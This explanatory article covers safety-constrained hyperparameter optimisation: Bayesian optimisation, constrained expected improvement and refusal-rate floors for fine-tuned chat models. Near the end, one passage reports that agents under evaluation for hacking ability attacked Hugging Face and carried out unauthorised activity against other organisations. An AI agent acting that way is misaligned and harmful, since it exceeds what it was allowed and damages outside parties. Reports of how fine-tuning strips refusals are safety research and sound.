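# Safety-constrained hyperparameter optimisation of machine learning models

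## Hyperparameters, trials and Bayesian optimisation

Hyperparameter optimisation is the search for good settings for training a machine learning model. A person, or more often a program, trains a model with one group of settings, measures its performance, and repeats this with other settings until time or money runs out. Safety-constrained hyperparameter optimisation also measures how safely each model behaves and sets a minimum for that measurement. In the strict version, the minimum applies to every model trained during the search, including those nobody intends to use.

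A neural network's weights are numbers that training adjusts step by step until the network's outputs fit the training data. *On Hyperparameter Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020) defines hyperparameters as the parameters that training cannot estimate directly from data, so someone has to set them beforehand. The lecture notes *Machine Learning* (2025) use the word more loosely, for anything people can control to affect learning. The standard example is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Others are the batch size (the number of training examples in each step), the number of layers in the network and the number of epochs, or passes through the training data. A configuration is a complete set of hyperparameter values.

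The choice of hyperparameters can matter as much as the choice of model. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of sentiment analysis, in which models classify reviews as positive or negative. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, reached 91.56% accuracy with good hyperparameters, while two convolutional neural networks, then the state of the art, reached 91.58% and 92.22%. The paper also reports that tuning the search procedure in the Go program AlphaGo raised its win rate in self-play from 50% to 66.5%.

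### Why each trial costs a training run

Training cannot usefully learn the hyperparameters along with the weights. For the sentiment classifier, training minimises the errors on the training data plus a penalty on large weights, which keeps the model from memorising its examples. A hyperparameter, the regularisation strength, multiplies the penalty. If training could adjust the strength too, it would make it as small as possible, because a smaller penalty always means a smaller loss. Franceschi and colleagues point out that with an allowed range from 0.00001 to 100,000, the answer would be 0.00001 whatever the data, which defeats the purpose of having a penalty. The learning rate has a different problem, since it does not appear in the training loss.

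So the judgement has to come from outside the training run. The practitioner trains a model to completion and then scores it on validation data that the training did not touch. In symbols, the quantity to optimise is

f(x) = M(A(D, x), V)

where x is the configuration, A is the training algorithm, D the training data, V the validation data and M the measure of performance, such as accuracy. One evaluation of f is a trial. Since A sits inside f, there is no way to read off f(x) without running the training. Franceschi and colleagues give the case of ResNet-50, a mid-sized image classifier, which takes more than two hours to train on a small standard dataset on one rented cloud machine; many algorithms take days. (Some methods stop unpromising runs early to save part of this.) The answer is noisy as well, because the random starting weights and the order of the data change from run to run.

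Some methods compute how f changes with a hyperparameter and follow the slope, but they need access to the inner workings of the training algorithm and suit only continuous hyperparameters. More commonly, people treat f as a black box, knowing only the score it returns for each configuration they try.

### Choosing what to try next

In grid search, the practitioner lists a few values for each hyperparameter and trains a model with every combination. In random search, a program draws configurations at random from chosen ranges and trains a model with each.

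Grids grow quickly, since five values for each of four hyperparameters already require 625 training runs. Random search works better when only a few hyperparameters matter. If three matter, and the good values fill half the range of each, a random draw succeeds with probability 1/8, and 23 draws give a 95% chance of at least one success, however many unimportant hyperparameters there are. But neither method uses the results of earlier trials to choose later ones.

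Bayesian optimisation uses every past result to choose the next trial. It runs as a loop:

1. Train models at a few initial configurations and record the results.
2. Fit a surrogate model, a cheap statistical model that predicts the result of any untried configuration and gives the uncertainty of the prediction.
3. Score the untried configurations with an acquisition function, a formula that turns each prediction and its uncertainty into a single number for how useful a trial there would be. Take the configuration with the highest score.
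4. Train a model at that configuration, add the result to the record, and go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

After the start, only step 4 is resource-intensive. The method dates from the 1960s and 1970s, and it became popular for tuning neural networks after 2012, when Snoek and colleagues used it to beat a human expert's settings on an image classification task. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) says it works best with at most about 20 continuous inputs and trials so demanding that only a few hundred can be run. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 70 million problems for Vizier, Google's internal optimisation service, which uses the method.

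Bayesian optimisation is not always the better choice in practice. It needs the result of one trial before choosing the next, so a team with hundreds of idle machines may finish sooner with random search. When trials are scarce, though, Bayesian optimisation has an advantage. Franceschi and colleagues compared the two methods on two regularisation settings for XGBoost, a widely used classifier, over 50 random seeds, and Bayesian optimisation consistently proposed better configurations.

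### The surrogate model, with an example

In an example with invented numbers, a company wants to fine-tune a chat model, which means training a finished model further on a narrower task. It has settled everything except the learning rate, for which it will consider five values. It has run three trials so far. Trial A, at a learning rate of 0.00001 (written 1e-5), gave a task accuracy of 61%; B, at 2e-5, gave 66%; and C, at 5e-5, gave 71%. The remaining candidates are D, at 1e-4, and E, at 2e-4.

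The usual surrogate model is a Gaussian process. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 papers on robot and controller hardware, and only one used a different surrogate. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, in this case of accuracy against learning rate. Before the first trial it covers a wide range of curves. Each result rules out the curves that do not pass through it (or near it, if the measurements are noisy), and the remaining curves give a normal distribution for the accuracy at every untried learning rate. The mean of that distribution, called the posterior mean μ(x), is the model's best prediction. Its spread is the posterior standard deviation σ(x), which is zero at learning rates already measured without noise and grows with distance from them.

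How quickly it grows depends on the kernel, a function k(x, x′) that states how strongly the results at two configurations should resemble each other. Typical kernels give nearby configurations a high correlation and distant ones almost none. For the chat model, let x be the base-10 logarithm of the learning rate and take the kernel

k(x, x′) = 36 · exp(−2(x − x′)²)

The 36 is a variance, so before any trial the accuracy has a standard deviation of 6 points around its prior mean, here set to 66, the average of the three results. The exponential makes the correlation 0.83 between learning rates that differ by a factor of two, and 0.14 between those that differ by a factor of ten. Frazier gives the formulas that combine kernel and results, in the case without noise:

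μ(x) = m + kₓᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ K⁻¹ kₓ

Here y is the list of results so far, m the prior mean, K the table of kernel values between every pair of tried configurations, and kₓ the list of kernel values between x and each tried configuration. The first line starts from the prior mean and corrects it using the trial results, with more weight on trials that resemble x. The second starts from the prior variance and subtracts the part explained by the trials. If the measurements are noisy, the noise variance is added to the diagonal of K.

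For D the formulas give a mean of 70.7 and a standard deviation of 2.2. For E, which is further from the data, they give a mean of 68.6 and a standard deviation of 4.6. The predicted mean is lower for E, even though accuracy has risen at every step, because this kernel lets predictions drift back towards the prior mean where there is little data. A different kernel would give different numbers. The choice of kernel is a substantive assumption about the world, and there are usually very few results to check it against.

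From the mean and the standard deviation come the confidence bounds:

lower bound = μ(x) − βσ(x)

upper bound = μ(x) + βσ(x)

The multiplier β sets how conservative the bounds are. At β = 1.96, the true value lies between them with 95% probability, provided the surrogate model is right. The bounds on accuracy are then 66.3 and 75.1 for D, and 59.5 and 77.7 for E.

### Expected improvement

An acquisition function has to balance exploitation, which means running trials where the prediction is already good, against exploration, which means running them where the uncertainty is large and the result may turn out better. The upper bound can serve as the score, since it is high in both cases.

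Expected improvement is the more common choice. Frazier calls it the most commonly used acquisition function, and *Adaptive Kernel Design for Bayesian Optimization Is a Piece of CAKE* (2025) still describes it as the default in many applications, although Stenger and colleagues recommend an information-based alternative when measurements are very noisy. The idea is simple enough. If f* is the best result so far, a new trial improves on it by f(x) − f* when it does better, and by nothing when it does worse. Nobody knows f(x) in advance, so the method takes the average over everything the surrogate model considers possible:

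EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − f*, 0)]

For a Gaussian process this average has an exact form,

EI(x) = (μ(x) − f*) Φ(z) + σ(x) φ(z), with z = (μ(x) − f*) / σ(x)

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. It rises with the predicted mean and also with the uncertainty.

In the example f* is 71, the result of trial C. The expected improvement is 0.74 points at D and 0.90 points at E. E's is higher despite its lower predicted accuracy, because its wider spread makes a large gain more likely and the formula counts any result below f* as zero improvement. So the company trains E next and gets 75%. Refitting the surrogate model with that result raises the prediction for D from 70.7 to 73.5 and reduces its standard deviation from 2.2 to 0.9. The company has budget for one more trial, runs D, and gets 74%.

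### The same five trials with a safety floor

That calculation ignored how the models behave. Suppose the company also sends each model a set of harmful prompts, such as requests for help with a crime, and records the refusal rate, which is the share of these prompts that the model declines to answer. The company requires a refusal rate of at least 90%. Accuracy is then the objective, which the company wants to maximise, and the refusal rate is the safety score.

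| Trial | Learning rate | Task accuracy (%) | Refusal rate (%) | At or above the 90% floor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1e-5 | 61 | 98 | Yes |
| B | 2e-5 | 66 | 95 | Yes |
| C | 5e-5 | 71 | 91 | Yes |
| D | 1e-4 | 74 | 84 | No |
| E | 2e-4 | 75 | 70 | No |

The figures are invented, but similar patterns occur in real fine-tuning. *DataRx* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning on ordinary tasks affects safety, found that the higher of two learning rates generally gave better task accuracy. It also found that a Mistral model, which had the weakest safety training of those tested, became substantially less safe even at 2e-5, where the invented model still refuses 95% of harmful prompts. The safe range evidently depends on the model, so a company could not copy it from someone else's table.

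Choosing the number of epochs involves a similar conflict. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that longer fine-tuning generally raised task accuracy, but the models also complied with more harmful requests. In the most extreme case, a Llama model fine-tuned on harmful data, the success rate of such requests rose from 1.5% to nearly 100% within 20 epochs. The trend was milder on mathematics and programming data. Training methods designed to protect safety slowed the trend but did not stop it.

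The measurement in the example is realistic too. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) tests its fine-tuned models on the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench, a public collection, and a program counts refusals by searching the answers for telltale phrases. On this test, a 90% floor would mean at least 468 refusals.

E has the best accuracy and D the second best, but both refuse too little to meet the floor, so the company releases C and gives up four points of accuracy. The two unsafe models never reach a customer, and the company can delete them immediately. Training them also showed roughly where the safe range ends. But both existed for a while, and the acquisition function had selected the less safe of the two as the most promising model to train. Does it matter that the company trained D and E if the model it releases is safe?

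## A safe final choice and safe trials along the way

That depends on what the company's 90% rule covers. If it covers only the model that customers get, training D and E did not break it, but if it covers every model the company trains, the search broke it twice. Researchers have also studied rules between these two, and the same five trials satisfy some of them and break others.

Each configuration x has a true safety score s(x), here its refusal rate, and the floor for that score is h, here 90%. A configuration is feasible if s(x) ≥ h, and a trial of an infeasible configuration is a violation. The search runs T trials, x₁ to x_T, and then returns a final choice x̂.

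| What the floor applies to | Requirement | The company's five trials |
|---|---|---|
| The final choice | s(x̂) ≥ h | Pass: C refuses 91% |
| Every trial | Pr(s(x_t) ≥ h for all t) ≥ 1 − δ | Two violations, D and E |
| The number of violations | at most B | Pass if B is 2 or more |
| The fraction of safe trials | at least 1 − α | 60% are safe |
| The average safety score | (s(x₁) + … + s(x_T)) / T ≥ h | Fail: the average is 87.6% |

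### What each rule allows

Constrained Bayesian optimisation is model-based search in which only the final choice has to be feasible. Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, use the example of a company that wants a low-calorie cookie that at least 95% of people like. The true share can only be estimated, however many people taste the cookie, so the final choice only has to be feasible with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user picks δ. The table treats the measured refusal rates as exact, but they are estimates too. If C's 91% were measured on 520 prompts, its standard error would be about 1.3 points, more than its margin over the floor.

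Safe Bayesian optimisation extends the requirement to every trial. The probability in the table covers the whole run. If each trial separately had a 95% chance of being feasible, and the trials were independent, a run of 50 would have only an 8% chance of containing no violation. The company had no such guarantee for its run, because its acquisition function did not account for refusal rates. The two violations in its log would not by themselves have refuted one, since δ allows for some runs with violations.

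A violation budget is a compromise between safe Bayesian optimisation, since a budget of zero gives something close to it, and constrained Bayesian optimisation, which has an unlimited budget. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (2020) sets a strict limit of B violations in T trials, and presents this as a rule for settings that are not safety-critical. A plain count treats D, which misses the floor by 6 points, the same as E, which misses it by 20. *VABO* (2021), a method for tuning controllers, lets the user weight each violation according to its size and limits the total weight. If the weight were the square of the shortfall, D would use 36 units of the budget and E would use 400.

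For a fixed number of trials, requiring a minimum fraction to be safe is equivalent to setting a budget for violations. If 80% of five trials must be safe, one violation is allowed. The allowance grows with the search, so at 80% a search of 1,000 trials may train 200 unsafe models. The rule is attractive because an algorithm can guarantee it under weak assumptions. SafeOpt, the best-known safe search algorithm, aims for no violations and has to assume that the safety score belongs to a particular family of functions. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) drops that assumption but accepts a violation rate above zero, which the user chooses.

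*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) sets out how this works. The algorithm keeps a running tally of excess violations and updates it after every trial:

new tally = old tally + η(err − α)

Here err is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, α is the target rate and η sets the speed of adjustment. The tally sets β, the multiplier in the confidence bounds, so the search becomes more cautious when violations run above target. With α at 0.2, a violation raises the tally by 0.8η and a safe trial lowers it by 0.2η, so four safe trials offset one violation. The algorithm corrects itself only after violations have happened, and the guarantee limits how often they happen but not how bad they are.

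An average is even weaker in one respect, because very safe trials can offset unsafe ones. If the company had trained D but not E, the average would have been 92%, and the search would have passed despite a violation.

### When accuracy is its own safety score

So far the objective and the safety score have been different measurements, but they can be the same. Suppose each model serves some customers during the search, and the company's only requirement is that no model's accuracy fall below 65%. Then A, at 61%, is the only violation.

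In this case a rule about the final choice adds nothing, because the search returns the most accurate model it has found, which will have reached 65% if any trial did. Only a rule about the trials along the way has any effect. The search also tends to move away from unsafe models as it improves, since a more accurate model is also a safer one. When refusal rate is a separate score, higher accuracy doesn't guarantee greater safety. The two most accurate models in the company's log are the two that violate the refusal floor. The company also needs a second surrogate model to predict refusal rates, because the first predicts only accuracy.

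### A fraction of safe trials in Vertex AI Vizier

Google offers the fraction rule in Vertex AI Vizier, the commercial cloud version of its Vizier service. Google Cloud documents two settings for a safety metric. One is the safety threshold, which is the floor and defaults to 0. Since a refusal rate can't be below zero, a company that forgot to set the threshold would have no floor.

The other setting is the desired minimum fraction of safe trials, from 0.0 to 1.0, which the algorithm should aim for at any time during the search. A value of 0.0 sets no minimum, and at 1.0 the algorithm tries to suggest only safe trials. The documentation describes the setting as "best effort", and neither setting is a probability like δ, so a user who enters 1.0 is not told how likely the algorithm is to succeed. With a threshold of 90 and a fraction of 0.8, the company's search would have missed its target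 as soon as it trained E, when the safe share fell from 100% to 75%.

Google Cloud's *google.cloud.aiplatform v1.types.StudySpec.MetricSpec*, the reference page for metrics, says that the objective must be a separate metric from the safety score. A company that wanted to maximise accuracy and also keep it above a minimum would presumably have to report accuracy twice, under two names.

### Expected improvement times the probability of feasibility

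Most work on tuning machine learning models under constraints asks only for a feasible final choice. Its standard tool is a small change to expected improvement. Gardner, Kusner and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Inequality Constraints*, derive it in two steps. First, f* becomes the best result among the feasible trials, so an accurate but unsafe model no longer sets the standard. Second, an infeasible trial counts as zero improvement, however accurate the model. Averaging over the predictions, as in ordinary expected improvement, then gives:

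EIC(x) = EI(x) · Pr(s(x) ≥ h)

A second Gaussian process, fitted to the safety scores, gives the probability that the safety score at x is at least h as Φ((μₛ(x) − h) / σₛ(x)), where μₛ and σₛ are that model's mean and standard deviation. For several independent constraints, the method multiplies their probabilities. *Predictive Entropy Search for Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (2015) traces the formula to Schonlau and colleagues in 1998 and describes the 2014 versions as independent rediscoveries.

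The product is exact only if the errors in the two predictions are independent, and in fine-tuning they may well not be. A run that changes the weights more than expected could make the model both more accurate and less likely to refuse. The product would then be too high, because the large improvements would coincide with the violations.

Suppose the method must choose between two configurations. One has an expected improvement of 3.0 and a 40% chance of being feasible, so it scores 1.2. The other has an expected improvement of 0.9 and a 99% chance of being feasible, so it scores 0.89. The method trains the first, although its surrogate model gives a 60% probability of a violation. This is correct if the constraint applies only to the final choice, because a violation wastes one training run, like any other unsuccessful trial, and the possible gain is much larger.

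The company's search gives a similar result. The company can fit a second Gaussian process to the refusal rates of A, B and C, using the same kernel as for accuracy and their average, 94.7%, as the prior mean. It predicts a refusal rate of 90.7% for D, with a standard deviation of 2.2, and 92.2% for E, with a standard deviation of 4.6. The chances of meeting the floor are then 62% for D and 68% for E. Multiplying these by the earlier expected improvements, 0.74 and 0.90, gives scores of 0.46 for D and 0.61 for E. So a method that takes the floor into account still trains E next, even though E is the least safe of the five models. E seems safer than D only because its prediction is closer to the prior mean, which happens to be above the floor.

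E's refusal rate of 70% then lowers the forecast for D to 80.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.9. D now has practically no chance of being feasible, so the method doesn't try it. D's true rate is 84%, so the surrogate model correctly predicts that D falls below the floor, but its standard deviation is far too small. The company ends up with one violation instead of two and avoids a training run.

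### How often constrained searches violate the floor

Gardner and colleagues consider infeasible trials useful because the surrogate model can learn the boundary of the feasible region from them. In one of their simulations, 14 of their method's 30 trials were infeasible, most of them close to either the best feasible point or an infeasible point with a good objective value. With random sampling, 22 of 30 trials were infeasible, and the search missed the optimum.

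They also tuned a fast approximate search for nearest neighbours, which classifies an item by the most similar items in the data. They optimised for speed, with the constraint that classification be no less accurate than with an exact search. Across eight datasets with 100 trials each, 54% to 97% of the constrained search's trials were infeasible. It violated the constraint more often than random sampling did on six of the eight datasets, but its final settings were faster on average on all eight. The researchers explain that speed often keeps improving right up to the edge of the feasible region, so the search has to try settings close to that edge to find the optimum. The company is in the same position, because its accuracy rises as refusals fall.

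At the start of a search, before any feasible trial has been found, f* does not exist and the formula has no value. Until then, Gelbart and colleagues ignore the objective and try the configuration most likely to be feasible, stopping when they are confident enough that one is feasible. *A General Framework for Constrained Bayesian Optimization using Information-based Search* (2015) argues that this can be inefficient because it doesn't use what the search has already learned about the objective.

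A search never has to violate some constraints. Gelbart and colleagues tuned 11 hyperparameters of a network for recognising handwritten digits, under a limit of one million weights. A program can count the weights from the configuration alone, so it can reject an oversized network before training it. The experiment also required that training not diverge (break down numerically), which the search could discover only by training the network. A refusal rate is like this second constraint, because measuring it requires a trained model.

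### When a trial returns only pass or fail

A trial may also show which side of the boundary it was on but not how far away it was. If a training run exhausts the machine's memory, for example, the only result is that it failed, and there is no accuracy to record either. A safety test that returned only pass or fail would also leave the distance unknown, though the model's accuracy could still be measured.

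Perrone, Shcherbatyi and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Max-Value Entropy Search*, designed an acquisition function for this case. They assume a hidden score behind the passes and failures and fit a second Gaussian process to it. The search then looks for the trial that would give the most information about y*, the value of the best feasible result:

I((y, z); y*) = H[p(y, z)] − E[H[p(y, z | y*)]]

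Here y is the objective at the candidate configuration, z is the pass-or-fail outcome, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The right-hand side is how much knowing y* would reduce the uncertainty about the trial's result, which equals the information the result would give about y*. Since y* is unknown, the program draws ten pairs of random curves from the two surrogate models, evaluates them at 2,000 configurations, finds the best feasible value in each pair, and averages over the pairs.

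The researchers compared this method with constrained expected improvement on ten tuning problems, with 20 repetitions each. Six problems limited model size, and four limited the error on one class of examples. About half of all random configurations were feasible. Constrained expected improvement had the fewest infeasible trials, 24%, but a poor average rank of 6.14 for the quality of its best feasible result (lower is better). Across its three settings, entropy search had 39% to 47% infeasible trials and average ranks of 5.17 to 5.60. The most permissive setting had the best rank but also the most infeasible trials.

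The differences in rank are modest, and the problems were small. Still, Perrone and colleagues call constrained expected improvement "overly conservative" because it violated the constraint in only a quarter of its trials. That description is fair only if violations during the search don't matter.

### Tuning hyperparameters for fairness

*Fair Bayesian Optimization* (Perrone, Donini and colleagues, 2021) applies one of these methods, constrained expected improvement, with a fairness constraint to classifiers that predict income, credit risk and reoffending. It measures unfairness as the difference between two groups, such as men and women, in the share of people who get a positive prediction. In the main experiments, this difference could be at most 0.05. Each search began with five random configurations, whether or not they met this limit, and the constraint applied to the model the search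 returned.

Changing hyperparameters alone had a large effect on fairness. Among random forests (classifiers made of many decision trees) that predict reoffending, accepting a drop in accuracy from 0.69 to 0.67 could reduce the difference between groups from 0.13 to 0.04. On the income data, the constrained search found its best fair random forest five times faster than random search. In one run shown in the paper, ordinary Bayesian optimisation concentrated on accurate but unfair models and never found a fair one.

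The team also compared the constrained search with five specialised fairness methods, using linear classifiers and a looser limit of 0.1. One of the five, which builds the fairness constraint into training, had a lower error than the constrained search on all three datasets, with 16.4% against 17.5% on the income data. The constrained search had a lower average error than the other four methods on all three datasets, although its lead over the closest of them on the income data was within the margin of error.

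The hyperparameters that influenced fairness the most were largely those that control regularisation. The researchers suggest that stronger regularisation reduces the weight a model can give to the sensitive attribute. Extreme regularisation makes the model predict the same thing for everyone, which satisfies every definition of fairness in the paper but makes the predictions useless. A chat model that refuses every request would also meet the company's floor, so the objective has to reward usefulness.

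These were small classifiers for tabular data, and the paper left language models to future work. Some later research on fairness has taken a different approach. FairRF (2026), for example, uses multi-objective search, which looks for a range of trade-offs and needs no limit set in advance.

### Penalties and multi-objective search

The simplest alternative to a constraint is a penalty. The company could subtract something from a model's accuracy for every point by which it misses the floor, and then run ordinary Bayesian optimisation on the result:

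score = accuracy − w · max(0, 90 − refusal rate)

At a weight w of 0.1, D scores 73.4, E 73.0 and C 71, so the company releases D, which violates the floor. At a weight of 1, D drops to 68 and E to 55, so C has the highest score. The choice changes from D to C at a weight of 0.5, but the company can calculate that value only from the results of the trials it wanted the weight to guide, and it would be different with different data. A weight sets how much extra accuracy makes up for a shortfall in refusals, whereas the company's rule was that no amount of accuracy makes up for a refusal rate below 90%.

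A very large penalty weight creates cliffs in the score, which smooth Gaussian processes fit badly. At a weight of 100, the score falls from 71 at C to −526 at D. Gelbart and colleagues tested a cruder penalty that gave every violation the worst possible value. Constrained Bayesian optimisation clearly beat it when they tuned a program that finds topics in text. But a milder penalty can do well. In the pass-or-fail experiments of 2019, a simple rule gave each failed trial the worst result seen so far. It achieved an average rank of 5.77, better than constrained expected improvement, and 28% of its trials were infeasible.

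Multi-objective search uses neither the weight nor the floor. It looks for the Pareto front, the set of configurations that no other configuration beats on one measure without losing on another. Stenger and colleagues note that this lets the person in charge see the available compromises before choosing one. In the company's log, accuracy rises and the refusal rate falls at every step, so all five models are on the front, and finding D and E would count as a success under this method.

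Multi-objective search is a good way to find out where a floor should be, but it wastes trials when a company already has one. The fairness researchers compared their constrained search with two multi-objective methods on the income data, using the same number of trials. The multi-objective methods found a better Pareto front overall, but the constrained search found better models within the fairness limit because it concentrated its trials there.

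### SafeTune

In *SafeTune*, d'Aloisio, Williams and colleagues (2026) applied the multi-objective approach to chat models. They searched for inference settings that make a finished model's answers less harmful and more relevant to the question. These settings control how the model generates text, so no trial involved training. They include the temperature (how random the choice of words is), the maximum length of an answer and a penalty on repetition. The search also chose among three system prompts, which are standing instructions such as "You are a safe assistant."

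The researchers first gave 137 harmful prompts to four small models, three times each. The share of harmful answers was 46.7% for Qwen3.5 0.8B, 29.2% for Gemma 3 1B, 5.6% for Llama 3.2 1B and 2.9% for DeepSeek-R1 1.5B. The last two often declined to answer, and their answers scored lower on relevance. Harmfulness and relevance had a correlation of 0.56 across all models and prompts, so safety and relevance were in conflict here too.

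They then tuned the Qwen model with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of configurations and repeatedly recombines and alters the better ones. With 20 configurations per generation and 15 generations, a search could evaluate about 300. Each search used one prompt, which the model answered five times per configuration. One program checked whether the answers were harmful, and another measured how closely they matched the prompt. The team ran ten searches for each of two prompts, one about a fake banking website and one about making bullets. For both prompts, the tuned settings gave significantly less harmful and more relevant answers than the defaults, with large effect sizes. The repetition penalty had the most influence, and the best configurations all had values below 1, which make the model more likely to repeat itself.

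This is thin evidence for safer models in general, and d'Aloisio and colleagues list the single model, the two prompts and the automatic judges as limitations. The comparison also favours the tuned settings, because the researchers scored them on the same prompt they had used in the search. With only five answers per configuration, the best of 300 will look good partly by luck. The finding about repetition may be an artefact of the relevance score, since an answer that repeats words from the question could score higher without being more helpful. SafeTune also sets no minimum level of safety, so a configuration with more harmful answers can stay on the Pareto front as long as its answers are more relevant.

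## When a training run needs a safety floor

The main objection to safe Bayesian optimisation for machine learning models is that training an unsafe model does not obviously harm anyone if the company lets nobody use it and then deletes it. For most fine-tuning, this objection is correct. Models D and E existed only on the company's own machines and answered harmful prompts only in the company's own test. A safety floor on every trial would have kept the company from training them, but it might not have made anyone better off.

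The objection has four premises:

1. A model does harm only through its answers and actions, so weights sitting on a disk harm nobody.
2. During the search, those answers and actions reach nobody outside the experiment.
3. Afterwards, the team deletes every model below the floor and releases only one that meets it.
4. A floor on every trial makes the search slower or its result worse.

If all four are true, a floor on every trial has a drawback and no benefit, so the company should apply its floor only to the final choice.

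### What a floor on every trial costs

The cost varies a lot. Suppose the company had run a trial only when the lower confidence bound on the refusal rate was at least 90%. After A, B and C, with β at 1.96, that bound is 86.4% for D and 83.2% for E, so the search would have stopped. The company would still have released C, but after two fewer training runs.

That was partly luck, because the surrogate model had estimated a 62% chance that D would meet the floor. If D had refused 91% of harmful prompts, the company would have given up three points of accuracy and never found out.

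A strict floor can rule out more trials in real searches. It would have ruled out most of the trials in Gardner and colleagues' nearest-neighbour searches, because those trials violated the constraint.

### Trials that reach other people

The premise that nobody outside the experiment is affected depends on how the company runs its trials. For a chat model, a rough formula for the harm is

expected harm = N · q · (1 − s(x)) · c

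where N is the number of requests the model receives from outsiders during the trial, q is the share of those requests that are harmful, s(x) is the refusal rate, and c is the average damage when the model grants a harmful request. In an offline trial N is zero, so the harm is zero whatever the refusal rate.

Now suppose the company measures quality by having each model serve real customers for a day. Each receives 100,000 requests, and one in 500 is harmful. Of those 200 harmful requests, C would grant 18, D 32 and E 60. Even A, the safest model, would grant 4, so a floor would limit the harm but not eliminate it.

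The company still wouldn't need a search algorithm that avoids unsafe configurations. It could train E, run the refusal test on its own machines and keep E away from customers if it failed. The company would lose one training run. A floor on every trial is hard to avoid only when the company cannot measure safety without exposing someone to the model. For example, if the safety score were the share of customers who came to harm after following the model's medical advice, a test on the company's own machines could at best estimate it.

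The need for a safety floor is clearest with physical machines. When an engineer tunes a robot arm's controller on the arm itself, each trial moves the arm, so testing a bad setting may swing the arm into a person.

The premise about deletion fails when models are released automatically. A program that retrains the chat model every night and publishes the most accurate version would publish E. A refusal test before publication would prevent that, so the floor belongs at the point of release. If the program published every model it trained, each trial would also be a final choice, and the two rules would be the same. Deletion can also fail if employees start using a promising model before anyone has tested it, or if somebody copies the weights.

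| Kind of trial | What a violation can do | Is a test after training enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline fine-tuning | Waste a training run | Yes |
| Tuning on live users | Give real people harmful answers | Yes, if an offline test can measure the harm |
| Tuning on a physical machine | Break the machine or injure someone | No, because the trial is itself the test |
| Training with automatic release | Put an unsafe model in customers' hands | Yes, if the program waits for the result |
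| Training agents with tools | Interfere with other people's computer systems | No, because the agent acts during training and testing |

The wasted run in the first row costs money but endangers no one, and the loss may be small. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025), each pass through some 15,000 training examples took about 45 minutes on two graphics cards. A run that fills a large cluster for weeks is a much bigger loss, and a team that can afford only one or two such runs has good reason to avoid failures. But it can weigh that cost against the expected gain, or set a violation budget. The company may decide that a 40% chance of a better model is worth one wasted run, but it has no right to gamble in the same way with the safety of someone the model might injure.

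### Agents that act during training

An agent is a model that can run code, browse the web or operate other software. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a high reward. The model therefore acts while its weights are still changing, before anyone has measured how safe the finished version is. If its tools connect to outside systems, its actions can affect people who have no part in the experiment.

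In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nearly 700 agents coordinated the attack, according to a report covered in *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (AFP, 2026). By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026).

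The attack on Hugging Face took place during an evaluation, the part of a trial that measures what a model does. A test after training protects customers from E, but it could not have protected Hugging Face, because the harm occurred during the test.

### How far hyperparameters change safety

A safety floor is useful in a hyperparameter search only if hyperparameters affect safety. For fine-tuning, the evidence that they do is good.

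Kim and colleagues started from earlier researchers' recipe, with a learning rate of 2e-5 and a batch size of 8 on each of two graphics cards. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, which already had safety training, on Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions and answers. They varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of epochs and gradient accumulation, which combines the gradients from several batches before updating the weights. Where a setting slowed learning, they trained for longer so that a model would not look safe just because it had learned little.

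After training, they tested each model on AdvBench's 520 prompts and counted refusals by searching the answers for certain phrases, a crude method that can miss refusals or count other answers as refusals. To measure usefulness, they had the language model GPT-4o score answers from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of general questions.

| Training data | Unsafe answers, standard recipe (%) | Unsafe answers, best settings (%) | Usefulness, standard recipe | Usefulness, best settings |
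|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 15.96 | 4.62 | 4.46 | 4.89 |
| Alpaca | 18.46 | 8.08 | 4.98 | 4.67 |
| Obedience examples | 45.77 | 0 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

Alpaca is another collection of harmless instructions. There are only ten obedience examples, which teach the model to do whatever the user asks. On Dolly, the number of unsafe answers fell from 83 to 24, far more than chance in the choice of prompts would explain. The standard recipe would have violated the hypothetical company's 90% floor on all three datasets, and the best settings would have met it on all of them.

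GPT-4o also rated how harmful the answers were, from 1 to 5. The average rating on Dolly fell from 1.59 to 1.34, a more modest improvement. Other models also improved but started out worse. With Dolly as the training data, the share of unsafe answers fell from 63% to 13% for a Qwen model and from 49% to 18% for a Phi model, so even the best settings left both short of a floor of 90% safe answers.

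Kim and colleagues think a model keeps refusing harmful requests only while its weights stay close to where safety training left them. High learning rates and small batches move the weights further, and models whose weights moved further tended to give more unsafe answers. When the researchers added random noise to the weights without any training, the model had lost its safe behaviour by a noise level of 0.004, while its usefulness was declining only slowly. If fine-tuning does something similar, a team that watches only task performance will get little warning that refusals are disappearing.

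The number of epochs had a less predictable effect. At a learning rate of 5e-5, unsafe answers stayed common however long training lasted. At 2e-5, longer training reduced them from 15.56% to 8.56%. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* reports the opposite pattern, with more epochs generally making models less safe. A surrogate model that treated the two hyperparameters separately could not capture how the effect of epochs depends on the learning rate.

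### Higher learning rates and weaker models

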